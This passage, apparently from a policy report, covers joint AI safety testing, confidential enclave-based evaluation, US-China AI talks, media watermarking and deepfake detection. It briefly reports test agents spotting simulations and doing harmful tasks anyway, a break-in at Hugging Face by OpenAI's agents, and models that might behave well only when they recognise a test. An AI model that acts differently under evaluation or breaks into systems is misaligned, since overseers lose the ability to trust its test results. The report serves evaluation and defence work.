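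The fraud and data-leak tests used only simulated tools, which are safer than real ones, but agents may detect the simulation. In English, at least seven responses showed signs that the agent had done so, and some agents carried out harmful tasks while warning against doing the same in the real world. More realistic simulations would help, and are a better remedy than connecting a test agent to a real bank or email service.

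### What the exercises changed

The exercises had their clearest effect on later exercises. After the pilot, the cybersecurity teams agreed on their prompts in advance. After February 2025, the Network used two graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet. Members also put the translated February prompts into Moonshot, where others can use them.

There are some signs of wider use. The Frontier Model Forum cites the February 2025 report in its guidance for developers on multilingual testing. The Network's July 2026 guidance recommends small first runs and human checks of automatic graders, which fits the lessons of the exercises. It is hard to tell how much of that guidance came from the exercises, because NIST says the members' earlier consensus reflected many of the American centre's own efforts.

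None of the published reports mentions a developer changing a model, a government writing a rule or anyone delaying a release because of the results. The design of the exercises made such effects unlikely. The pilot and the February exercise tested models that were already public, and the February summary warns readers not to treat its results as evidence that a system is unsafe or fit for release. The two models in the February exercise were named but not matched to their scores, and the models in the agent exercise were not named, so a bank could not have used the scores to choose between models.

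Anonymity makes it easier to discuss mistakes in method, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the main focus of the agent exercise was improving methods rather than ranking models. This approach was reasonable for early exercises, when a fault in one laboratory's software could move a score by six points. It is less convincing as a permanent policy, because the same staff could instead be testing models before release. Agreements between a company and a single institute seem a more direct route to pre-release testing. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft will work with the British institute on evaluating high-risk capabilities and safeguards, while it plans to share priorities and methods through the Network.

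A fourth exercise could test whether joint testing makes models safer. Suppose the partners find 200 Swahili jailbreaks that work on a current model. They could give the developer 100 chosen at random, keep the other 100 secret, and run both sets on the next version. If only the first set stops working, the developer has probably blocked particular prompts. If the success rates of both sets fall much more than those of similar attacks in languages the partners did not report on, the joint test has probably made the model safer.

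## Sharing tests that are too sensitive to publish

The Network could share its fraud and school-maths questions among ten members because a leak would have done little harm. Missing a biological, chemical or cyber danger is worse than missing almost any other, since a model that helps one person build a weapon could harm thousands. This makes a second institute's check especially valuable. But publishing the questions for these tests can show attackers which steps experts find difficult, and show other governments how much the test writers' government knows. It also exposes the tests to contamination.

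### Five levels of disclosure

An institute can help its partners without publishing its test. The table runs from the least disclosure to the most.

| What the test's owner does | What the partner learns | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Shares only its conclusions | The verdict on a model | The partner trusts the owner's competence and honesty |
| Shares its methods | How the owner writes questions, brings out a model's abilities and grades answers | The owner trusts the partner not to leak the methods; the partner trusts the owner to follow them |
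| Tests a model that the partner submits | How its own model did | The partner trusts the owner with the model, or the owner trusts the partner with the prompts, depending on whose computers they use |
| Gives vetted partners access | The questions and the models' answers | The owner trusts named people, their computers and their government |
| Publishes the test | Everything | Nobody has to trust anyone, but the owner can't take the test back |

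Partners can often act on a test's conclusions without seeing its questions. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the American safety institute, finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, about three weeks after its release. CAISI reported that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with, and allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. A partner could keep the model out of a government laboratory on this basis. But the conclusions alone would not let a partner check whether the questions were fair, which a Chinese partner would have reason to do.

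Some methods are much safer to share than others. UK AISI reports that the Network advises deciding a test's purpose first. That advice is safe to publish, but a working jailbreak helps criminals as well as testers.

Testing a submitted model has the best record so far. Britain's institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine models before release, according to CEPA, an American think tank. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release.

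With vetted access, each additional person or computer could leak the tests. Security is hard even for a single institute. In October 2026 UK AISI described both the changes it had made to protect its tests of dangerous capabilities and the work it still had to do. Countries that want to vet each other's testers could draw on the debate about letting outsiders work inside AI companies. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators that no leading AI company owns, that control what they publish, and whose pay does not depend on their findings.

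Vetted evaluators can also see dangers that a test of the finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development than such a test. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

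### A proposal for Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes have the most to disclose because the leading Western developers work with them. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) suggests they ask whether information useful to the Network contains company secrets, and whether a leak could make AI more capable or threaten national security. If both answers are no, they should share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. Where an answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

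| Thurnherr's category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Lessons on running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray area" | Early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, test results once a model is public |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

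In this scheme, a test result moves from "high trust" to "gray area" on the day the model is released. This protects the developer but gives other countries no advance warning. A model released in California can reach users in Kenya the same day, before Kenya's institute learns what the Americans found. A short confidential notice, such as "expect weak safeguards on biology", might give partners time to prepare without revealing how the model works.

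Thurnherr also acknowledges that the categories are broad. "Detailed test methods" covers tests of both scam messages and pathogen design, and no institute should treat the two alike. Thurnherr warns too that excessive sharing could produce a "monoculture", with every institute using the same methods and missing the same dangers. Partners can reduce this risk by sharing definitions and software while a few of them independently write tests for dangerous capabilities.

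### Testing without seeing the other side's secrets

Normally, either the evaluator sends its prompts to the developer's computers or the developer hands over the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid this choice by bringing the test and the model together in a sealed environment. Partners who also want proof that nobody changed the questions can follow a five-step procedure.

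1. **Commit to the test.** The owner puts the questions through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a different fingerprint, so the owner can't secretly replace a question later. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the questions.
2. **Start a secure enclave.** An enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory. The company that runs the computer can't read the contents. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.
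3. **Check the software.** The chip takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for. This signed report is called an attestation. Each side compares it with the fingerprints it expects, which it can calculate by building the same software from public code. Each also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so nobody can reuse an old one.
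4. **Load the model and the test.** Only now does each side send its encrypted files. Both must approve the code that will process them. If one side wants to hide part of its code, software can confirm that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
5. **Release the score.** The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

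*MedPhysBench* (2026), a medical physics benchmark, published a fingerprint for 1,200 hidden test items and separate fingerprints for the software that contains their wording and the grader. A developer can ask the benchmark's makers to run the test but receives only aggregate results. The makers generate the items from a secret key, so they can replace a leaked set by choosing a new key.

A partner can work out a file's contents from its fingerprint if the contents are easy to guess. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a partner could calculate the fingerprint of each one and find the match almost at once. Adding a long random number to the file before taking its fingerprint prevents this.

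Someone other than the owner should eventually compare the questions with the fingerprint. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes sealed exams for language models in which the organisers publish the tasks afterwards, so that anyone can reproduce the results. Publishing the tasks suits a maths exam better than a test about nerve agents, which two or three vetted people could check instead.

Even a score can reveal what is in the test. A developer could submit a model, train it to refuse every virology question, and submit it again. If 30 of 300 answers changed from right to wrong, at least a tenth of the test would be about virology. Partners should therefore limit the number of runs. They should also round the score, because malicious test code could hide stolen data in the decimals. A score in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits of information.

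### What the demonstrations cost

| Date and participants | Model and test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: Anthropic, the British institute, OpenMined | GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset | 28 minutes, mostly staff time |
| 2025: University of Cambridge | Llama 3.1 8B on three public benchmarks | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 without an enclave on a graphics processor |
| June 2026: Pour Demain, Tinfoil | GLM-5.1, including its internal signals | 33 to 38 per cent more time |
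| August 2026: Google DeepMind, AVERI, Singapore's institute, MLCommons, OpenMined | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts | Under 5 per cent more computing |

Only the Google demonstration protected real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, used AILuminate prompts that no model had processed, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local setting. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software co-ordinated the test, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

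*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the Google demonstration, gives no scores, so it is evidence about the procedure and not about the model's safety. The under-5-per-cent figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand, so more than a score left the enclave. Any test that needs human graders will have to let answers out in this way, and the graders will need somewhere safe to keep dangerous ones.

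The larger weakness is how much the evaluators had to trust Google. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues add that removing Google's proprietary code from the model software would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the software or restrict it to the agreed functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement, but a rival government probably would not.

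The Cambridge prototype was expensive mainly because it ran on ordinary processors. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) report in *Attestable Audits* that similar processors without an enclave cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens. The prototype also generated only 1.84 tokens a second, so a test with 1,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 45 hours, compared with 25 minutes on their graphics processor. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU questions, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed version. Partners who test a compressed model may therefore underestimate what the original can do.

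Even with a confidential test, a developer could submit a cautious model and sell a different one. Schnabl and colleagues also address this problem. In their design, a user's prompt goes to a model in another enclave, which returns a signed record with each answer. The record confirms that the answer came from the model that took the test, and includes the test result.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, wanted to examine what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had argued that testers need such access to uncover hidden risks. It might help them detect, for example, a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, attribute most of the delay to the inspection software, which makes the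 main processor send instructions to the graphics processors one at a time over an encrypted link. They estimate that an enclave usually slows computation by 5 to 7 per cent. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclaves and supplied the ones used in the audit.

Model size is becoming less of an obstacle to using enclaves. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves could not span several graphics processors, but Pour Demain used eight for a model with about 744 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how newer systems encrypt the links between processors. The largest models need many machines working together, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step.

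Physical security is harder to fix. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, finds that enclave makers have tended to give up resistance to physical attack for speed. Partners therefore need to agree on who can enter the room where the computer is kept.

Confidential testing may take more staff time than computing time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the 2024 pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer files, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation, with everyone already on the same call. Two years later, legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck. It would help to share a standard contract and a set of test programs that several institutes have already reviewed, neither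 of which contains secrets. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined that is meant to inform voluntary standards for confidential testing.

### When rival companies test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simpler exchange in mid-2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models that the other had already released, and both published their findings in August. They gave each other access over the internet and relaxed some of the safeguards around the models. Neither company handed over weights, but each company's prompts passed through the other's servers, so the tests were not double-blind.

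OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and invented more facts. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users with harmful requests much more readily, including some about biological weapons. Every model except o3 sometimes agreed with users too easily.

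These comparisons are rough because each company had designed its tests around models it knew well. The exchange was still useful, since both companies published unflattering results about their own products and customers could see each model's weaknesses. It also needed no new technology, so other developers could copy it for subjects where a leaked prompt would do little damage.

Competition law may discourage AI developers from sharing sensitive tests. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that developers fear regulators could object to collaboration on safety, and that this fear can prevent it even if the law would allow it. Exchanging safety scores seems fairly harmless, but an agreement to delay a dangerous model might look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead proposes legal protection for responsible safety work and official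 guidance on what companies may do together.

### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments need political approval to share even a harmless test. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On 20 September 2026, economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence". The governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but not to conduct joint testing.

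US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that a US-China dialogue on AI had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. As of 17 November, the talks due that month had not yet taken place. Bessent wanted a channel through which either side could promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its models. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

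The United States and China have common ground for more technical cooperation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries and finds overlapping concerns about the transparency and reliability of AI systems. A shared test of whether medical chatbots give consistent answers in English and Mandarin would fit these concerns.

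If the partners start with a subject like this, a leak would do little harm, and they could find faults in their procedure before risking anything valuable. They could also try out different enclaves, since the best-known ones depend on American chipmakers that a Chinese institute may not trust. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, but this makes results more trustworthy and leaks more likely. Suppose three enclaves each have an independent 2 per cent chance of being compromised. An attacker would need to control all three to make them produce the same false result, which has a chance of 1 in 125,000, but the chance that at least one leaks the questions is about 6 per cent. Partners can accept that risk for a test of medical chatbots, but hardly for one on pathogens.

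The main argument against starting small is that success with harmless questions is weak evidence of how either government would behave with something worth stealing. Officials could also point to an easy project as progress for years while the most important dangers go unexamined. China also has more to gain than the United States from a procedure that opens closed models to outside tests. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2 without Chinese help because the weights were public, but Chinese testers can't download the leading American models. Washington may therefore see little reason to hurry.

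The two governments could avoid some of these problems by running a harmless test under the full confidential procedure, on computers in a country both accept, such as Singapore. They could agree at the start on a date for deciding whether to try a sensitive subject. Warnings about biological and cyber dangers shouldn't wait for that date, because either government can send a conclusion through the incident channel without sharing the test behind it. This requires named staff on each side and a common definition of a serious incident, which Thurnherr counts among the easiest things to share.

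## Agreeing on how to mark AI-generated media

Marking AI-generated images requires more participants than sharing a confidential test, which can be useful even between two institutes. The generator has to apply the mark, platforms have to keep it, and viewers need software that reads it. Suppose generators mark 80 per cent of AI images, platforms keep 70 per cent of the marks, and 60 per cent of viewers have software that shows them. The chance that a viewer sees the mark on a given AI image is then 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 34 per cent. Raising the generators' share by 20 points, so that every AI image is marked, would increase the chance to 42 per cent, while raising the viewers' share by 20 points would increase it to 45 per cent. Partners therefore gain most by working on the weakest step.

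### Provenance records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes OpenAI and Meta, writes the main standard for provenance records. It calls these records Content Credentials. If a photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that follows the standard, and a newspaper later edits it, the picture's Content Credentials can record both steps.

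1. **The camera describes what it did.** C2PA requires every record to include at least one action, such as creating a file or opening one for editing. Another field distinguishes a camera's picture from an AI model's.
2. **It ties the description to the picture.** The camera calculates a hash of the picture, the same kind of fingerprint that institutes can publish to seal a test, and puts it in the record. If someone changes the picture without updating the record, the fingerprints no longer match.
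3. **It signs the record.** The camera uses a secret key, and a certificate shows which authority vouches for that key.
4. **The newspaper adds its edits.** Its software keeps the camera's record and adds a new entry. If an editor uses AI to remove a lamp post, the entry can point to the part of the picture that changed, as C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) explains.
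5. **The reader's software checks the result.** It recalculates the hash, verifies the signatures and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

The trust list matters because anyone can create a key and sign a false record. To get a certificate from a listed authority, a manufacturer has to pass a security evaluation of its product. The official list has replaced an interim one, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*.

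Even an honest manufacturer can sell a device that signs media incorrectly. ImgKey's *C2PA adoption status* (2026) reports that Nikon suspended signing on its Z6 III camera in 2025 because of a flaw in the camera's software, and that the affected certificates were marked as untrusted on the trust list. Withdrawing trust stops new forgeries, but it also casts doubt on genuine photographs the camera has already signed.

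A valid provenance record doesn't prove that a picture is truthful, because a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene just as it would a real one. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that its records are not a complete solution to misinformation and describes them as a complement to fact-checking and forensic work.

### Invisible watermarks

A screenshot of a picture doesn't copy the record attached to it, but a watermark is more likely to survive because it is part of the picture. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, changes pixels in a pattern that people can't see but software can read. Google's partners on SynthID include Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

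A detector has to decide how much of the pattern is enough. Suppose a watermark has 48 bits, each 0 or 1, and the detector reports a match when 40 or more are right. In an unmarked image, each bit is right by chance half the time. Of the 2⁴⁸ possible patterns, 465,174,935 have at least 40 correct bits, so the chance of a false match is

465,174,935 ÷ 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.0000017,

or about 1.7 in a million. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 170 of them.

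A stricter threshold would flag fewer images, but compressing or cropping an image can flip some of the bits. The table shows what happens if an edit has a 10 or 20 per cent chance of flipping each bit, independently of the others.

| Bits that must match | Unmarked images that pass | Marked images found, 10% of bits flipped | Marked images found, 20% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 359 in a million | 99.9% | 85% |
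| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 95% | 36% |
| 44 | 0.8 in a billion | 47% | 2% |

Two countries could therefore use the same watermark and reach opposite verdicts on the same image. Partners need to agree on the threshold as well as the watermark, just as they need a common scoring rule for a benchmark. They should also allow for the number of detectors in use. A fact-checker who runs an image through 20 companies' detectors, each with a false-match rate of 1.7 in a million, has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of at least one false match.

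Text watermarks depend on word choice. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which word is chosen. In watermarked text, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead, and anyone with the key can later check whether the words match the choices it would produce.

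In a simplified watermark with two equally good words at each choice, text from another source would match the key at 20 choices in a row about one time in a million. If Claude only corrects a person's draft and makes five such choices, all five would match by chance one time in 32. The watermark is therefore weak in short or lightly edited text. It is also weak in computer code and factual passages, which leave little choice of words.

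A text watermark also can't distinguish writing from editing. If Claude translates an article a person wrote, Claude chooses every word and the translation carries its watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofreading or formatting may trigger one. A newspaper that treated every marked article as machine-written would wrongly attribute some of its reporters' work to AI.

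### Combining the two

OpenAI marks its images with both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that C2PA records hold more detail, while SynthID is more likely to survive a screenshot. In July, OpenAI extended the watermark to audio.

If a watermark contains an identifier, software can also use it to recover a lost record from a database, provided someone maintains the database and lets others search it. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, Canadian and British cybersecurity agencies, discusses this approach. It proposes a third layer, matching a fingerprint of the media itself, which can work even if both the record and the watermark are gone.

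### Where marks get lost

The best measurements are of how often platforms label AI-generated media. In October 2025 Indicator, an online publication, posted AI images and videos 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

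Indicator counted only the labels that viewers could see, so its count excludes marks that platforms kept but did not display. Andy Parsons of Adobe told the publication that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Viewers see no label whether a platform discards the data or uses it only internally, but a platform that already reads the data only has to display it.

Platforms miss some marks because companies use different formats. Meta's image generator labels its images as AI-generated in a metadata field defined by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, and IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* concludes that those three platforms don't check the field. Meta helps to steer C2PA, yet Indicator found no C2PA records on images from Meta's generator.

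Most pictures have no signed record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports 15 records among 6,845 images sampled by mid-2026, or 0.22 per cent.

Detectors are patchy too. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of generative AI. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven appeared to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

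Deliberate watermark removal is harder to prevent than accidental loss, because attackers can test their edits against a public detector. Companies can limit how many images each person checks, but journalists, police and researchers have good reasons to check thousands. Forgers can also copy an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph, for example to help a soldier dismiss evidence of a war crime as AI-generated.

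Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the biggest gap in marking AI-generated media. The software around a model usually writes the provenance record, so users who run the model themselves can remove that step. Developers can build a watermark into the model itself, which is harder to avoid, but fraudsters can still choose a model whose developer doesn't mark its output.

### The Network's research agenda

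Australia and Canada led the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (July 2025). Like the agenda from the Network's launch, it covers model safeguards, existing ways to mark and trace synthetic content, and better methods, such as text watermarks that survive translation. A fourth priority is to study how such content spreads, how people use marks, and how both affect public trust.

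Partners who have to choose a mark now would benefit most from an evaluation of the existing ones. The agenda notes that attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, but cites research suggesting that marks can reduce harm from less skilled people. Both can be true, and only a common test would show how much skill an attacker needs to defeat a mark.

The agenda isn't binding. It names nine of the Network's ten members as supporters, all but the United States, although the US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* (2024) had called for research on many of the same problems. None of the Network's three published joint tests covers media marks. A year after the agenda appeared, the EU's code of practice on marking still said that recognised benchmarks had yet to emerge, and allowed companies to use internal ones until then. Translation is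 also still a problem. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists it among the changes that can make a text watermark undetectable.

A joint test of marks would be fairly easy to organise. Partners could take 1,000 marked images from several generators and compress, crop, screenshot, and print and scan them. They could then post copies on the same platforms from different countries and record which marks survive. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on each survival rate would be at most about 3 percentage points. The companies would only have to let the testers use their detectors, without revealing how their watermarks work.

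### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU, China and India all require some marking of synthetic media, but they place the duties differently.

| | Hidden mark | Visible label | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machine-readable mark; under the code, usually signed metadata and a watermark | Deepfakes and some AI text on matters of public interest | The code encourages signatories that run platforms to keep metadata |
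| China | Label in the file's metadata | Required on many kinds of synthetic content | Must detect labels and keep them |
| India | Permanent metadata or an identifier, where technically feasible | Prominent label on synthetic audio and images that look real | Large platforms must ask uploaders and check their answers |

The EU's duties began on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary way to show compliance. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the part on marking, including Google, Meta, Microsoft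 and OpenAI. The image generator Midjourney was not among them, though the law applies to providers whether or not they sign.

The code asks for two layers of marking on images, audio and video because no single method works well enough. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. Signatories must also offer free detectors, though they may limit access to text watermark detectors to journalists, researchers and other verified experts.

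At present a fact-checker has to try each company's detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. Under the code, they can accept queries through a common interface, add a public signpost to each file that shows which detector to use, or run a shared detector. A common interface looks like the best choice for cooperation between countries, because each company can keep its watermark secret and a newcomer can join without changing anyone else's system. A signpost saves more computing, but an attacker may be able to remove it like any other mark.

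China's labelling measures, which have applied since September 2025, are stricter on platforms than the EU code is. Platforms are where Indicator found so many labels missing. According to a comparison by the vendor Truth Vouch (2026), the measures also require providers to keep generation logs for at least six months. India's rules, as amended in February 2026, forbid online intermediaries to let users remove the required labels or metadata.

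Much of the hidden information could be the same everywhere. A signed record could state that AI made the file and give the company, the system, the time and a unique number. IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that fits the EU code's description of signed metadata. California's law requires similar details from providers with at least a million users. It took effect on the same day as the EU's. China's national standard has its own metadata format, so a company would have to write the same facts twice, but this takes little extra work because one file can hold both versions.

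Visible labels are harder to reconcile. EU law allows a discreet disclosure for art and satire, so a film that meets its rules might need a more prominent label elsewhere. Privacy rules also differ, as the EU code makes logging optional and asks for short retention periods, which fits poorly with a six-month minimum elsewhere. Governments could agree now on what information hidden labels should contain and let each country set its own rules for visible ones.

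A law in one jurisdiction can also spread a mark to others without any negotiation. Anthropic added text watermarks because of the EU's rules but applies them worldwide, since it has no durable way to limit them to one region. Readers in Kenya therefore get marked text without their government having to ask for it. They don't automatically get the detector, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, including regulators, media and researchers.

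### Formats from the standards bodies

A government may hesitate to write an industry group's specification into law, especially if its own companies have little say in that group. International standards bodies are a more neutral source. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, works with ISO and IEC in the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, which maps existing standards and looks for gaps. ISO has published ISCC, a standard for media fingerprints, and the first part of JPEG Trust, a framework for judging whether to trust an image. It has also been working on an international version of C2PA's specification.

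Watermarks are further behind. The EU code calls for standards for both the watermarks and the interfaces that read them. Partners should probably start with the interfaces, since a standard watermark would give every attacker the same target and might be out of date by the time the members approved it.

### False confidence and anonymous witnesses

Critics fear that viewers will take an unmarked fake for a real picture. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images in someone's feed are AI-generated. If the platform labels 100 of them, 200 of the 900 unlabelled images are AI-generated, or 22 per cent. If it labels 270, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled images are, or 4 per cent. A missing label is then a better sign that a picture is real, but those 30 fakes probably include most of the ones made to deceive, and viewers have less reason to doubt them.

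Companies reply that a detector should never call an unmarked file genuine. OpenAI's tool returns "not_detected", and OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that the file may still have come from OpenAI or from another company's model. This is sound practice for a tool for experts, but someone scrolling through a feed doesn't see that warning. Platforms could label each picture "marked as AI", "recorded by a camera" or "origin unknown", so that an unmarked picture doesn't appear to have passed a check. They could also use detectors that work without a mark, although the EU code describes these as not yet mature enough to meet its requirements.

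Officials could use the absence of a "recorded by a camera" label to dismiss a video of police violence filmed on an old phone, which creates no signed record. A witness whose phone does sign recordings may worry about what the record reveals. The Network's agenda warns that metadata can identify a creator, and that others could track a robust watermark without that person's consent. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a technical review of the standard, also covers privacy and identity.

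C2PA has answered part of this criticism. It removed references to people and organisations from the core standard and left identity to a separate working group, so a record can show how someone made a file without naming them (C2PA, 2024). Anthropic's text watermark carries no information about the user either. The EU code requires detection services to delete uploaded files immediately after checking them.

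A record can help identify the person who filmed something even if it doesn't include their name. If it gives the exact minute and the camera model, and only three people at a protest owned that model, the police can narrow their search to those three. Cameras and phones should therefore let people turn off signing or remove details before they share a file. Courts and newsrooms that accept signed records should also keep accepting unsigned footage, and check it against witness accounts, weather, landmarks and other recordings of the same event.

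## Testing deepfake detectors on shared data

Most pictures and recordings carry neither a watermark nor a provenance record, so a deepfake detector has to examine the content itself. The detector is usually a neural network trained on labelled examples to score fakes higher than genuine files. Some video detectors score individual frames, for example 32 spread evenly through the clip, and average the results. Others examine how the picture changes from frame to frame. The user sets a threshold, and the detector flags any file that scores above it.

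Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold for labelling a file fake. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

### Why detectors fail on new generators

A detector learns whatever separated fakes from genuine files in its training data, but the next generator may leave different traces. Many detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with altered faces. Newer models generate the whole scene, so there are no edges of a pasted face for a detector to find.

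In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video models to imitate 271 real clips of one person speaking, then tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++. The best detector scored 69.7 on the new clips, down from 89.9 on a recent set of face swaps and talking faces. Another, Effort, scored 13.6 on videos from Grok Imagine, which means that in about 86 of every 100 pairs of one real and one fake video, it rated the real one as more likely to be fake. Volunteers who watched silent five-second clips also struggled, recognising 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76 per cent of the genuine ones.

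Newer training data helps, but not reliably. Retraining the best detector on clips from one model, HunyuanVideo 1.5, raised its average score from 76.0 to 82.3 on the types of video held back from training. Its score on Grok Imagine rose from 66.5 to 96.8, while its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 70. When the detector was retrained on clips from LTX 2.3 instead, its average fell to 72.3. Countries have good reason to pool clips from many generators, because nobody can tell in advance which one will provide the most useful examples.

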